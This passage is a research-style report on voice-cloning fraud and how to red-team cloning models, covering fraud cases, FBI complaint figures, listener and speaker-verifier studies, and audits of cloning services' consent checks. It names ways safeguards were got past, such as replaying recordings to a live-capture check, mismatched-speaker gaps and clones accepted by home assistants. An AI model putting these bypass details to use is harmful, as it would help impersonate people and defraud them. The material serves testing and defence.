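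At 8:57 a.m. on Saturday, January 20, Kramer emailed a script to an acquaintance who knew how to use AI tools. By 10:13 he had two versions of the message in a copy of Biden's voice, for which his father paid the acquaintance $150. The script was about 100 words long. It told Democrats to save their votes for November and included "malarkey", which Kramer considered Biden's signature catchphrase. By 7:12 p.m. on Sunday, a calling company had placed 9,581 calls. The calls displayed the number of a former state party chair who was running a campaign for Biden. Kramer had chosen a local number because he thought people would be more likely to answer it.

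The former chair complained to the state attorney general's office the next morning, the press reported the calls that day, and the White House confirmed that the message was fake. Investigators then traced the calls through the phone companies to Kramer. The FCC also cites Pindrop, a company that sells voice-fraud detection, which analyzed the audio after thousands of people had received the calls and concluded that it came from ElevenLabs, a commercial speech generator.

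The legal outcome is mixed:

- **Regulator:** The FCC's fine was for displaying a false caller number with intent to defraud and cause harm, not for cloning as such. Lingo Telecom, which carried the calls, agreed to pay $1 million, as WBUR (2024) reported.
- **Criminal court:** A state jury acquitted Kramer on all charges in June 2025, according to New Hampshire Public Radio's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025). The charges were voter suppression and impersonating a candidate, as Ramer (2025), in *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*, reports.
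- **Civil court:** A federal judge ordered Kramer to pay $7,500 to each of three plaintiffs after he refused to take part in the case, according to The Laconia Daily Sun. The League of Women Voters, which joined the lawsuit, says that the order concluded the case because the three companies involved had already settled. Insurance Journal (2025) reported in December that Kramer planned to defy the order.

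The acquittal does not weaken the evidence of cloning, because Kramer admitted creating the calls. The size of the harm is much less certain. The FCC could count the calls, but the count doesn't show how many people believed the message or stayed home because of it.

### A staged kidnapping in California, 2026

*Scammers used AI to clone her daughter's voice and fake a kidnapping* (Arshad, 2026) describes a call that Deborah Del Mastro, of Martinez, California, received from an unknown number in May 2026. A man told her that a Mexican drug cartel had kidnapped her 37-year-old daughter, then played what sounded like her daughter crying, apologising and saying she was scared. Del Mastro followed the man's orders for five hours and wired $5,400 to Mexico from several locations. When her daughter did not appear at the grocery store where the man had promised to release her, Del Mastro rang her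 and found that she had been at work the whole time.

Here the familiar voice said only a few words, and the man did the rest of the talking as himself. He ordered Del Mastro not to speak and asked whether anyone was with her, which left her little chance to check the story.

The headline says the scammers used AI, but the evidence in the article is that a mother recognized a panicked voice as her child's. Martinez police were still investigating in October. An actor might also have fooled her, since sobbing disguises a voice and few parents often hear an adult child sob. Testers can learn from the case how such a fraud proceeds, but it is weak evidence of what a voice generator contributed.

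### What the FBI's figures count

Individual cases cannot show how common these frauds are. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) summarises complaints about online crime that the public sent to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center. It is the first edition to report AI-related losses separately, as KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026) notes. The categories closest to the cases above are these:

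| Type of crime | AI-related complaints | AI-related losses | All losses of this type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 4,356 | $632.0 million | $8,649 million |
| Business email compromise | 135 | $30.3 million | $3,047 million |
| Confidence and romance fraud | 626 | $19.0 million | $929 million |
| Government impersonation | 260 | $7.1 million | $798 million |
| All types | 22,364 | $893.3 million | $20,877 million |

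Business email compromise includes fraud by people who pose as executives to obtain a payment. Confidence fraud includes "distress" scams, in which someone imitates a relative in trouble. Victims reported losing just over $5 million to distress scams. People aged 60 and over filed 14% of all AI-related complaints but reported 39% of the losses.

The FBI applies the label "AI Related" to any complaint that refers to AI, whether the reference is to a cloned voice, a chatbot's emails, a fake profile picture or a celebrity video. It gives no separate total for cloned voices. Its breakdown by type covers only about 13,500 of the 22,364 complaints, so shares calculated from it are approximate.

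The total could also overstate or understate AI-enabled fraud. Victims who never suspect a clone won't mention AI, and many victims report nothing. Others may blame AI for the work of a human mimic. The FBI argues that the gap between AI-related investment losses and all investment losses shows that many victims don't realise how far AI was involved. That may be true, but the gap would also exist if most investment frauds did not use AI.

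Complaints can show which kinds of fraud people associate with AI and how much money they say they lost. They can't show how often an attack succeeds, because most people who hang up on a suspicious caller probably never report it. They also can't show a trend yet, because the FBI did not record the AI label in 2023 or 2024.

### Surveys and vendors' claims

Surveys include some victims who never file a complaint, but they rely on the same guesses about whether AI was used. Arshad cites one by Gallup and the Stop Scams Alliance, which estimated that 15 million American adults lost about $68 billion to scams in 2025, more than three times the losses reported to the FBI. The survey attributed 12% of the scams to AI or a deepfake, compared with 2.2% of the FBI's complaints. The two percentages come from different groups of people answering different questions, so the gap between them is a poor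 measure of how many victims the FBI is missing.

Figures from companies that sell protection need even more caution. The security company McAfee found that three seconds of speech could produce a clone with an "85% match" to the original. This does not mean that 85% of listeners would believe the clone, and without knowing how McAfee measured the match, a tester cannot tell whether it would deceive anyone.

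A Hong Kong legislator asked the government about a study that reportedly found a tenfold rise in deepfake scams in early 2024. The police had received three cases of deepfake fraud since they began keeping separate statistics in 2023, one of which involved swapping faces in loan applications. A tenfold rise can start from a very small number, or it can be measured in attempts that were never reported to the police.

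Police records can miss cases too. A later Hong Kong government reply puts the number of deepfake frauds from January to November 2024 at three. But according to the Hong Kong government's *LCQ11*, from July 2026, the police keep no separate count of AI use in blackmail cases because they regard AI as a tool rather than a category of crime. The number of cloned-voice cases among the 2,143 blackmail reports between January 2025 and May 2026 is therefore unknown.

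None of these sources reliably shows how often each type of fraud occurs, so testers should not use them to weight their scenarios by frequency. The figures are more useful for checking that a test plan hasn't left out a costly type of fraud.

### Four scenarios to test

The cases lead to three scenarios, and laboratory results add a fourth, the bank login:

| Scenario | Audio needed | Must it be live? | Line quality | Who must be deceived |
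|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family emergency call | A few seconds of crying or pleading | No, if someone else does the talking | Ordinary phone call | A frightened close relative |
| Executive payment request | Several minutes of businesslike speech | Yes on the phone; no in a staged meeting | Phone or compressed video call | An employee who may know the executive well |
| Political message | One recording of under a minute | No | Phone, voicemail or online clip | Many strangers who know the voice from broadcasts |
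| Bank voice login | A set phrase or an unpredictable one | Only if the phrase is unpredictable or staff ask questions | Phone call | A speaker verifier, and perhaps a member of staff |

For the family emergency, testers should start with a clip like those people post online, in which the speaker is usually calm or cheerful, and ask the model for a few seconds of panicked speech. A model that copies a calm voice well may sound less like the speaker when it generates sobbing. The best judges are people who know the speaker and hear the generated clip once, over a phone. They may still be harder to fool than a real victim because they know they are in a test. Shintre similarly said in 2019 that some fake voices would not fool a listener in a calm setting.

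Testers should run the executive request both live and recorded. In a live test, the clone's operator has to answer unexpected questions, so every long pause, skipped word or lapse in accent counts against the attack, and testers should report the result of every attempt. In a recorded attack, the operator can discard bad takes, so testers should report the best of several clips.

To test the political message, testers first check whether the service will produce a politician's voice. If it does, they can send the clip through a phone line and see whether detectors still recognise it as fake. The same clip can stand in for false celebrity endorsements, which feature in the FBI category with the largest losses and place similar demands on the model. Counting fake clips is a poor way to estimate harm, because by May 2024 Hong Kong police knew of 21 deepfake videos of officials or celebrities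 but had no reports of anyone losing money as a direct result.

None of the frauds described here involved a bank's voice login. HKCERT's *Deepfake*, advice from Hong Kong's computer emergency response team, warns in general terms that deepfakes may get past voice recognition. A stronger reason to test bank voice logins is that Hong and colleagues found in experiments that a strict verifier still accepted a large share of cloned clips. Testers can enrol a volunteer's voice, submit clones of it and count how many the verifier accepts at the bank's own threshold. They should report this scenario as a laboratory risk until they can compare it with a documented fraud.

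Testers should try each scenario first with the voice alone, to see what the model contributes. They should then add the supporting details a fraudster would use, such as an email or a plausible caller number, to get closer to what a victim would face. A company that hires remotely might also test job interviews, since the FBI describes applicants who use altered voices, apparently to get into company networks.

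### Call-backs and code words

No report of the energy firm, Arup or Del Mastro cases mentions a detector between the fraudster and the victim. Even a detector that was highly accurate in the laboratory could have helped only if it had been installed in the phone network, the handset or the meeting software and had warned the victim before the money moved.

Installing a detector for everyone would also produce mostly false alarms, because cloned calls are presumably rare. Suppose a phone company screens a million calls, 100 of which use cloned voices, with a detector that misses 2% of cloned calls and wrongly flags 2% of genuine ones. It would catch 98 clones but also flag about 20,000 genuine calls, so customers would soon learn to ignore the warnings.

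In all three cases, the victim discovered the fraud by contacting the real person or office, but only after sending money. A call-back rule moves that check to before the payment. Whoever receives a request for money hangs up and calls the supposed requester on a number they already had. *AI is making financial scams harder to spot* (Huffman, 2026) similarly advises verifying unexpected requests through a phone number or app that the recipient already trusts.

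Audio analysis tests whether the sound is synthetic, so even a good detector could lead an employee to trust a human mimic, whose voice is bona fide. A call-back avoids this mistake because it checks whether the real person made the request. It also works against a perfect clone, an unseen generator and an edited recording of the real person.

Under the rule, the number called must not come from the suspicious call or email. The caller display doesn't prove who is calling either, as Kramer's robocalls showed. The rule also has to cover a company's most senior people, because a fraudster imitating the chief executive will try to use that authority to get round it. A call to the real chief executive before the first transfer would probably have saved the energy firm €220,000.

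A family code word serves a similar purpose when the other person can't be reached. IFEC (2025), an investor-education body in Hong Kong, includes a pre-agreed word among the police's tips against deepfake fraud. A fraudster who clones a daughter's voice from her public videos won't find the secret word in them. The word should not be a pet's name or anything else a stranger could find online, and the family needs a new one if somebody reveals it on a suspicious call.

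Code words are less reliable in a staged kidnapping. The supposed victim may say only a few words before the kidnapper takes the phone back, and a relative who really was in danger might forget the word. So a wrong or missing answer is a reason to check further rather than proof of fraud. In Del Mastro's case, it might have helped more if a second person could have called the daughter while the caller kept her mother on the line.

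The police also suggest asking a video caller to make specific gestures or speak another language. Either request should expose a recording like the one in the Arup case, because a recording cannot respond. Both requests are weaker tests of a live clone. Qwen3-TTS was trained on ten languages, so a fraudster with a translation tool might be able to answer in a language that neither the fraudster nor the real person speaks.

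Call-backs and code words do little against a political robocall, because few voters can call the president to check the message and the fraudster doesn't need them to reply. Protection against these calls has to come from the service that generates the voice, the companies that carry the message, and a quick public denial.

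## Measuring how well the model imitates a particular person

In a family emergency scam, the cloned voice has to convince a listener, while in an attack on a bank's voice login it has to pass a speaker verifier. Testers need to measure imitation with both people and software, because listeners' judgments sometimes differ from verifiers' results for the same clone.

### Two questions for listeners

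Whether a cloned voice sounds human is a separate question from whether it sounds like a particular person. A clone might sound perfectly human but not much like its target, or sound slightly mechanical and still be recognisable. Earlier experiments mostly tested only whether listeners could tell real voices from synthetic ones. Mai and colleagues (2023) found that listeners could do this about 70% of the time, but the study used only one English and one Chinese speaker, in clips of 2 to 11 seconds.

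Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, asked both questions about 220 speakers living in the United States. They used ElevenLabs to clone each speaker's voice from their answers to two prompts. The test clips averaged about five seconds, and a different group of listeners answered each question.

For the identity question, 304 listeners heard pairs of clips with different words and decided whether the same person was speaking in both. The researchers didn't tell them that some of the voices were AI-generated. When a pair contained two different people, the researchers had chosen people with similar voices. The median listener answered as follows:

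| Pair of clips | Answered "same person" |
|---|---|
| Two real clips of one person | 100% |
| A real clip and a clone of the same person | 83% |
| Two clones of one person | 100% |
| Real clips of two people with similar voices | 11% |
| A real clip of one person and a clone of another | 4% |

On this scale, the clones scored about four-fifths of the way from a similar-sounding stranger to the real person. They also sounded consistent with each other, so a victim who got two calls from the same clone probably wouldn't notice a change of voice.

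Three hundred listeners heard one clip at a time and decided whether it was real or AI-generated. They correctly identified about 67% of the real clips and 61% of the clones; guessing would give 50%. About a fifth of the listeners did no better than chance on the clones.

Longer clips made listeners better at telling real voices from AI voices. In the identity experiment, longer clips also made listeners more likely to answer "same person" when both clips were real recordings of one speaker or when one was a clone of the speaker in the other. A long message may therefore help a fraudster sound like the right person while also making it easier for the victim to notice that the voice is synthetic.

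Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, tested whether clones can sound more real than human voices, as some AI-generated faces look more real than photographs. They played 50 British residents single sentences in 40 human voices and 40 ElevenLabs clones, each clone made from about four minutes of speech. The clones could sound as real as the human voices, but not more so. Listeners also rated the clones as more dominant than the human voices, which might matter when a fraudster imitates an executive.

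Lavan and colleagues removed breaths, clicks and background noise from both the human and cloned clips, and regenerated clones with obvious faults. Choosing good clones is realistic, but removing a real person's breaths and hesitations may remove some of the evidence that the person is real.

For their 2026 paper *Analysis of the security and privacy of smart personal assistants*, Palacios-Castrillo, Palacios and colleagues collected 890 judgements through an online game, in which players were right 57% of the time. The game mixed the researchers' own clones with clips from an older public collection, so that figure does not describe any particular generator. Players recognised clones from the commercial service PlayHT as AI only 8% of the time, compared with 33% for clones from Lovo, another commercial service.

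*Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* found that brief training changed how listeners' brains responded to AI speech but did not make the listeners any better at recognising it. A short training session may therefore not teach a company's staff to recognise cloned voices.

### What listening tests leave out

In all of these experiments, listeners judged voices at a computer because they were asked to, and they had nothing at stake. A parent who hears a child crying on the phone is trying to work out how to help, and may never consider whether the voice is synthetic. Listeners in Barrington and colleagues' naturalness experiment were also told to expect AI voices, and half the clips were AI-generated, so these listeners were probably harder to fool than a real victim.

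Knowing the speaker could make a listener better or worse at detecting an imitation. A mother may notice that a word isn't pronounced the way her daughter says it, which a stranger would miss. But she may also recognise the voice within a second and stop listening critically. The experiments with strangers can't show which effect is stronger.

The effect of a bad phone line is also hard to predict, because it removes some of the detail that identifies a speaker but can also hide a clone's faults. The number of times people can listen matters too. *Mapping Computational Personality Rights via Audio Embeddings and Human Perception*, a speaker-matching study from Northwestern University, lets participants replay the clips as often as they like and answer "I cannot decide". Those rules suit a study of voice similarity better than a test of phone fraud.

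### How a verifier compares two voices

A speaker verifier usually compares the embeddings of two recordings, the lists of numbers a and b, by their cosine similarity:

similarity = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

The top line multiplies each number in one list by the matching number in the other and adds up the results. Each list can be treated as an arrow in space, and the bottom line divides by the lengths of both arrows so that only their directions affect the score. A score of 1 means the arrows point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles.

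Real embeddings often have about 200 numbers, but this invented example uses three. Suppose a customer's enrolment recording gives (2, 1, 2) and a new call gives (1, 2, 2). Both arrows have length 3, so their similarity is (2 + 2 + 4) ÷ 9, or about 0.89. A call from someone else gives (2, −2, 1), which also has length 3, so its similarity to the enrolment is (4 − 2 + 2) ÷ 9, or about 0.44. With a threshold of 0.6, the verifier accepts the first call and rejects the second.

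To pass the verifier, a clone only needs an embedding close enough to that of the enrolment recording. It can have faults that any listener would hear, if they barely change the embedding. Many cloning models also use a speaker encoder to represent the target's voice, so they rely on much the same kind of embedding as the verifier.

### ASVspoof 5's attacks on the reference verifier

The ASVspoof 5 organisers measured how well each attack imitated its target by running the clips through a common speaker verifier. Wang and colleagues describe it as the ECAPA-TDNN speaker encoder followed by cosine similarity. Its equal error rate (EER) was about 5% against human impostors and above 20% against 14 of the 16 evaluation attacks.

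The organisers had no money for human listeners, so they used a program that predicts how natural people would find a clip. Its EER shows how well the naturalness scores alone could separate clones from real speech. A figure near 50% means the program found the clones about as natural as real people. These are the results for some of the attacks, in per cent:

| Impostor speech | Verifier's EER | Naturalness program's EER |
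|---|---|---|
| Other people's real voices | 5.2 | – |
| MaryTTS | 49.8 | 13.1 |
| ZMM-TTS | 44.6 | 43.1 |
| YourTTS, public version | 38.4 | 56.0 |
| XTTS, public version | 31.9 | 49.6 |
| DiffVC | 10.0 | 9.2 |
| DiffVC with an adversarial filter | 29.3 | 0.8 |

MaryTTS fooled the verifier most often, probably because it joins pieces of the target's own recordings. Its predicted naturalness, however, made its speech easy to tell from real speech. The adversarial filter made DiffVC's clones much better at fooling the verifier but also made them sound worse. A team that measured only naturalness would have ranked both MaryTTS and the filtered DiffVC clones among the weaker attacks.

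These EERs probably understate how many clones would get past a verifier in use. The threshold that accepts 32% of XTTS's clones also rejects 32% of real customers, which no bank would tolerate. Relaxing the threshold to reject only 5% of real customers would let more clones through. MaryTTS's clones had scores that overlapped almost completely with those of the real speakers, so a threshold that accepted 95% of real recordings might accept a similar share of clones.

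The results for YourTTS show why testers need to run the actual model they are judging. A version that contributors trained on the challenge's data had an EER of 1.5% in the development set, so it imitated people no better than a random impostor would. The public version, trained on other data and with a different speaker encoder, had an EER of 38.4% in the evaluation set. The two sets differ in speakers and compression, but those differences are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

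Components shared by the generator and the verifier can also distort the measurement. ZMM-TTS and the reference verifier represent voices with the same type of encoder, trained on the same speech dataset. The ZMM-TTS clones may therefore have matched the features this verifier measures better than they matched the person's voice. This cannot fully explain the high EERs, because YourTTS and XTTS use a different encoder and MaryTTS uses none. A tester should still include a verifier that shares no components with the generator.

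### Synthetic copies of home assistants' users

Palacios-Castrillo and colleagues tested products that people have at home. They registered one person's voice on an Apple HomePod Mini, an Amazon Echo Show with Alexa, and a Google Home Mini, then played clones of that voice to each device. They counted a clone as accepted if the device treated it as the registered user:

| Cloning system | Apple | Google | Amazon |
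|---|---|---|---|
| Resemble.AI | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |
| PlayHT | Rejected | Accepted | Accepted |
| Coqui XTTS v2 | Rejected | Accepted | Accepted |
| SV2TTS | Rejected | Rejected | Accepted |

Generic synthetic voices never passed as the user, so the clones succeeded because they resembled the user. The devices checked the voice only in the short phrase that wakes them, so each verifier received about a second of speech. None of the recordings used to make the clones contained that phrase.

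An accepted clone could do different things depending on the device. Google's device revealed personal information about the user's contacts. Apple's device handled messages only when the owner's iPhone was nearby, so a clone alone was not enough to access them. When it accepted the Resemble.AI clone, it answered "you sound like" the user rather than "you are", apparently because the match was less certain. Amazon's device had completed a purchase before anyone had registered a voice, so its acceptance of all four clones may reflect a lenient check more than good imitation.

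Resemble.AI's clones were the ones that got past Apple's verifier, but human listeners would have ranked the clones differently. In the online game, players recognised Resemble.AI's clones as AI 27% of the time and PlayHT's only 8% of the time.

The experiment's main weakness is that it used only one registered user. The researchers ran at least ten trials for each combination and found the devices very consistent, but repeated trials with one user can't show whether the devices would accept clones of anyone else. The paper also contradicts itself on whether Resemble.AI could learn from any recording or needed the target to read set phrases. This matters because a fraudster can find a recording of a public talk more easily than get a stranger to read a script.

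These results are a poor guide to a bank's login, which may be stricter than a home assistant and may ask for more speech or combine the voice with other checks.

### A protocol for testing imitation

Testers should clone only people who have agreed to it in writing. The agreement should explain what the clones will say, who will hear them and when the team will delete them. Relatives and colleagues who act as judges also need to know what they will hear, particularly if the test includes simulated distress.

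Each speaker should record in at least three sessions, preferably on different days and devices. The first session provides the sample for cloning, the second is used to enrol the speaker in the verifier, and the third provides genuine recordings for comparison. If the cloning sample and the enrolment came from the same session, the clone might match the enrolment's room and microphone as well as the voice. In ASVspoof 5, each target speaker's enrolment and genuine test recordings also came from different sessions.

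Wang and colleagues use three kinds of trial that also suit an imitation test: genuine recordings of the claimed speaker, real recordings of other people, and clones. The acceptance rate for the claimed speaker's recordings gives a ceiling, since a clone that passes as often as the real person could hardly do better, and the rate for other people's recordings gives a floor. Testers should set the verifier's threshold with these two kinds of recording before they look at any clones, then report the acceptance rate for all three.

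The cloning samples should vary in length, for example 3 seconds, 10 seconds, one minute and four minutes. Barrington and colleagues used two short answers and Lavan and colleagues used four minutes of speech, but their experiments differ in too many other ways to show how much the extra speech helped. Using the same speakers and sentences at every length would show how much it helps the model under test. If the clones are already convincing at 3 seconds, a fraudster may need only a voicemail greeting.

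A test needs enough speakers of each accent and language to support conclusions about that group. Lavan and colleagues used 40 speakers: 18 Americans, 18 Britons, two Australians and two Indians. That was adequate for their question, but two speakers provide almost no evidence of how well the model copies Indian speakers. If the model can generate a person's voice in a language that person doesn't know, testers should measure this separately, with judges who speak the language.

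Testers should generate a fixed number of clips for every speaker and condition. They should report the average result, which matters for live calls, and how often at least one clip succeeds, which matters for recorded attacks. If each clip has a 30% chance of passing the verifier and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of five passes is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%.

Different listeners should judge identity and naturalness, as in Barrington et al., because asking whether a voice is AI-generated makes listeners suspicious. The judges should include both people who know the speaker and people who don't, and both groups should hear some clips over a phone line, at the lengths the fraud scenarios require. Compression also affects speaker verifiers, and in ASVspoof 5 it raised the reference verifier's EER against human impostors from 2.2% to 6.0%. A clone's results over a phone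 line therefore need to be compared with results for genuine speech recorded over the same line.

### Why averages hide the people most at risk

Testers should report the results for every speaker, because a model may copy some people far better than others. In this invented example, a team plays a verifier 100 genuine recordings and 100 clones of each of ten speakers:

| Speaker | Genuine recordings accepted | Clones accepted |
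|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 3% |
| 2 | 95% | 6% |
| 3 | 96% | 2% |
| 4 | 94% | 8% |
| 5 | 96% | 4% |
| 6 | 95% | 5% |
| 7 | 93% | 7% |
| 8 | 60% | 57% |
| 9 | 96% | 93% |
| 10 | 98% | 95% |
| **Average** | **92%** | **28%** |

The verifier can barely distinguish speakers 9 and 10 from their clones, but the averages make the model look like a mediocre imitator whose clones pass much less often than real people do. The median, 6.5%, is even more misleading because it doesn't depend on how high the worst results are.

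Speaker 8 shows why each person needs a baseline from their real voice. The verifier accepts the clone 57% of the time and the real person only 60% of the time, so the model has copied this speaker almost perfectly too. The clone's acceptance rate is moderate because the verifier works badly for that voice.

Three of the ten speakers are therefore highly vulnerable, but a sample of ten gives only a rough idea of how common such people are. If the team had picked its speakers at random, the true share could plausibly lie between about 7% and 65%. Recruiting more people would narrow that range, but generating another thousand clips of the same ten would hardly help. Even if none of 30 randomly chosen speakers were vulnerable, up to about 10% of the population still could be. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 speakers without a single case.

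The team should then look for what the vulnerable speakers have in common, such as an accent, an age group or a type of recording, and test more people like them. It could also check whether their voices were in the model's training data, although that may not be the cause. ZMM-TTS was trained on speech from a dozen people who also appeared in the ASVspoof 5 evaluation, and its clones of those people fooled the verifier no more often than its clones of the other speakers.

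## Testing the controls on whose voice can be produced

Once testers know how well a model imitates people, they need to find out whether users can get it to produce someone's voice without that person's permission. A cloning service has to distinguish customers who have permission from those who don't, usually with a consent check. A conversational assistant should speak only in the few voices its developer chose, so testers check whether it ever uses another. Neither control affects someone who downloads a model and runs it on their own computer.

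### Four kinds of consent check

The simplest control is a tick-box where the customer declares a right to clone the voice. It may help the company close an account later, but it does not stop anyone who is willing to lie.

A service can instead ask for a recording of someone reading a consent statement and check the words with a speech recogniser. This check doesn't identify the reader, so a customer could upload a clip of a stranger as the voice sample and read the statement themselves. Some services therefore compare the speakers in the two recordings. Others use live capture, which records directly from a microphone during the session so that nobody can upload a file made earlier.

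| Control | What a pass shows | Who can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Tick-box | The customer made a promise | Anyone willing to lie |
| Recorded phrase | Somebody spoke the right words | Anyone willing to read them aloud |
| Phrase matched to the sample's speaker | The two recordings sound like one person | Someone with a good enough imitation |
| Live capture | The sound reached a microphone just now | Someone who plays audio to the microphone |

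If every customer reads the same phrase, anyone who obtains a recording of it can reuse it. Using a new phrase for each request prevents this, unless someone can synthesise the new words.

Hugging Face's *Voice Cloning with Consent* (2025) describes a demonstration that combines several of these ideas. A language model writes two new sentences for each speaker, one giving consent to the use of a named cloning model and the other adding a wider range of speech sounds. If the speaker reads them correctly, the cloning model learns the voice from that same recording, so nobody can consent in one voice and submit a sample of another. Hugging Face also recommends accepting sound only from a microphone, but acknowledges that someone could still produce the sentences with another speech generator.

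Any check that requires a new reading also excludes people who have lost their voices to illness and want to rebuild them from old recordings. A service may reasonably make an exception for them. Testers should then test the exception too, because a fraudster could claim to need it.

### The Consumer Reports audit

Consumer Reports, an American non-profit that tests consumer products, examined six voice cloning companies in March 2025 and reported in *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* that four of them failed to take basic steps against unauthorised cloning. According to IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025), the investigators tried to clone a Consumer Reports employee's voice from existing audio. ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo let them proceed after they ticked a box or made a similar declaration.

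The other two companies had technical checks. Resemble AI required a recording made in real time, but NBC Miami reported that the investigators easily got past this by playing a recording from a computer. Descript required a spoken consent statement, which was hard to fake except with a clone from another service. NBC counted Resemble AI among five companies whose safeguards were easy to bypass, while Consumer Reports counted only the other four, which it said lacked basic safeguards.

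Price was no obstacle either. A custom clone cost $5 at ElevenLabs and $1 at Resemble AI, and the other four services charged nothing.

Gradient Flow's *The Rise of Voice Cloning* notes that the sample was small, that the study relied partly on what companies said about themselves, and that some companies did not reply. Using only one employee's voice is less of a limitation for the four services with tick-boxes. A tick-box works the same way for everyone, so one successful attempt is enough to show that there is no technical check. For Resemble AI, the bypass shows that an attack can work, but not how often.

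Using an employee's voice also left one kind of safeguard untested. Biometric Update's *Hi mom, it's me* reports that ElevenLabs, in its response to the audit, cited software that blocks the voices of hundreds of public figures. An ordinary employee would not be among them, and neither would most victims of a family emergency scam.

Consumer Reports called for a technical way to confirm the speaker's consent. Its recommendations included a unique spoken statement for each request and a watermark in the generated audio, according to Axios' *AI voice-cloning scams* (2025).

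### Speechify's new check

Speechify's only consent check in the 2025 audit was a tick-box, but its service for software developers now has one of the more detailed checks. According to Speechify's *Migrating to verified voice-cloning consent*, the developer's program requests a phrase for a named speaker, who reads it aloud. The phrase works only once and soon expires. Speechify compares a transcript of the recording with the phrase and keeps the recording as evidence of consent.

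Speechify added the speaker comparison in August 2026. Before that, a customer could read the phrase aloud and clone someone else's voice, according to Speechify's changelog for its *API*, the interface through which other companies' programs use the service. The API documentation already listed an error code for a mismatched speaker, but the service did not return it. A tester who relied on the documentation and never submitted a mismatched pair would have wrongly concluded that the control worked.

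Until September 23, developers could also avoid the new process by sending the speaker's name and email address, as they had before. Speechify then switched off the old method for all customers and API versions. It gave less than its usual 12 months' notice because it considered unchecked cloning a safety liability. Voices already cloned still work, so any cloned with a false name and email address may remain available.

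Speechify's *Voice cloning consent* also limits cloning through the API to paid plans. That creates a payment record, which may help investigators but doesn't show whether the customer has permission to clone the voice.

The guide describes refusals for a misread phrase, a mismatched speaker and an unusable recording, but not for replayed or synthetic speech. The developer's own program records the speaker and sends the recording to Speechify, so Speechify has to rely on that program to capture speech live. Red teamers should test whether Speechify accepts replayed or synthetic speech.

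These changes apply to the API, but Speechify also sells a cloning tool called Studio directly to the public. *Draft Complaint* (2026), which the Consumer Federation of America prepared with UCLA law students and addressed to US regulators in July, alleges that Studio's safeguards verified nothing. Studio asked users to read a script, but in the federation's tests it accepted a recording of different words. The testers cloned the voices of a private individual and President Biden, and used the Biden clone to generate the message from the New Hampshire robocalls. They also found that a voice cloned in Studio worked in Speechify's free text-to-speech product, although Speechify reserved cloned voices for paying Studio users.

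The complaint is an advocacy document, but it describes tests that others can repeat. It also gives testers a reason to try every product and account type that can reach the same voice model, because a strong check on the API does little good if the same customer can obtain the voice on a website.

### OpenAI's rules for custom voices

OpenAI restricts cloning from recordings to eligible customers, who have to contact its sales team. They submit a consent recording and a sample of up to 60 seconds, and the two must come from the same person. Each organisation can create at most 20 voices this way. A fraudster would have to get business approval before reaching the audio checks, and the approval process is a serious obstacle if staff carry it out carefully.

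OpenAI's consent phrase is fixed, and OpenAI rejects any departure from the wording. The phrase comes in 16 languages. In the English version, the speaker states that they own the voice and consent to OpenAI using it to make a synthetic voice model. Customers can use one consent recording for several attempts to create a voice.

A fixed phrase is convenient for a voice actor, but it doesn't identify the customer, the date or the purpose, so a recording made for one customer would contain exactly the words another customer needs. This risk may be acceptable while OpenAI limits who can apply. If OpenAI opened the service to everyone, it would rely much more on the fixed phrase as a safeguard.

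Any OpenAI API customer can also create a voice for the GPT-Live assistant from a written description, with no recording or consent. Each organisation can have up to 100 such voices. OpenAI tells customers not to request a named person, public figure or fictional character, and warns that the voices may not be unique. A description such as "a warm adult voice with a low pitch" fits many people, so this is probably a poor way to imitate a particular private individual. Testers still need to check whether the service refuses requests for famous people's voices, and whether a verifier matches any of the resulting voices to those people.

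### ElevenLabs' conflicting descriptions

ElevenLabs offers two kinds of cloning. Instant cloning is zero-shot, while professional cloning adjusts the model to a particular speaker and needs at least 30 minutes of audio.

ElevenLabs' *Voice cloning* describes a verification step for both instant and professional cloning. The step uses what the company calls voice captcha, which is supposed to confirm that the customer is the person in the samples. But *Instant Voice Cloning*, also from ElevenLabs, only has customers upload or record audio, name the voice, and confirm that they have the right and consent to clone it. That is much like the process Consumer Reports found in 2025. ElevenLabs' *Clone your voice in every language, in minutes* and its safety page mention verification only for professional cloning.

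According to the API documentation, a request for an instant clone doesn't include a consent recording, but ElevenLabs can reply that the new voice "requires verification". The company may therefore verify some instant clones and not others. The documentation doesn't confirm this, so testers should submit samples from several consenting people and record which ones trigger the check.

A fraudster is more likely to want an instant clone than a professional one. ElevenLabs accepts as little as ten seconds of audio for an instant clone, while a professional clone needs half an hour of clean speech, which few private individuals have online. A thorough check on professional cloning would still leave fraudsters able to use instant cloning.

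ElevenLabs acknowledges that its verification guarantees only that the customer was present and took part, not that the recording belongs to them. It also relies on tracing misuse, since it can link any generated audio to the account responsible. This may lead investigators to a fraudster, but usually only after someone has heard the cloned voice.

A list of blocked voices can also block honest customers by mistake. ElevenLabs' *What are No-Go Voices?* describes a safeguard that prevents clones resembling prominent public figures. The software presumably compares each new sample with every voice on the list, and each comparison could produce a false match. Suppose the list has 300 voices and each comparison has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false match. If the comparisons are independent, the chance that an honest customer matches at least one voice is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 26%.

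No company would accept a blocklist that turned away a quarter of its customers. Wrongly blocking only 1% would require a false match rate of about 1 in 30,000 per comparison, so the software would have to count only very close voices as matches. It would then be more likely to miss a noisy or unusual recording of someone on the list. Testers should use several recordings of each listed person, made in different years and conditions, and count how many unlisted people the software blocks.

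### A consent check is a speaker verification system

A service that compares the consent recording with the sample is doing the same check as a bank's voice login, which compares a call with an enrolment recording, and the company must likewise choose a threshold for a match. A strict threshold rejects honest speakers who have a cold or use a different microphone, while a loose one accepts people who sound alike.

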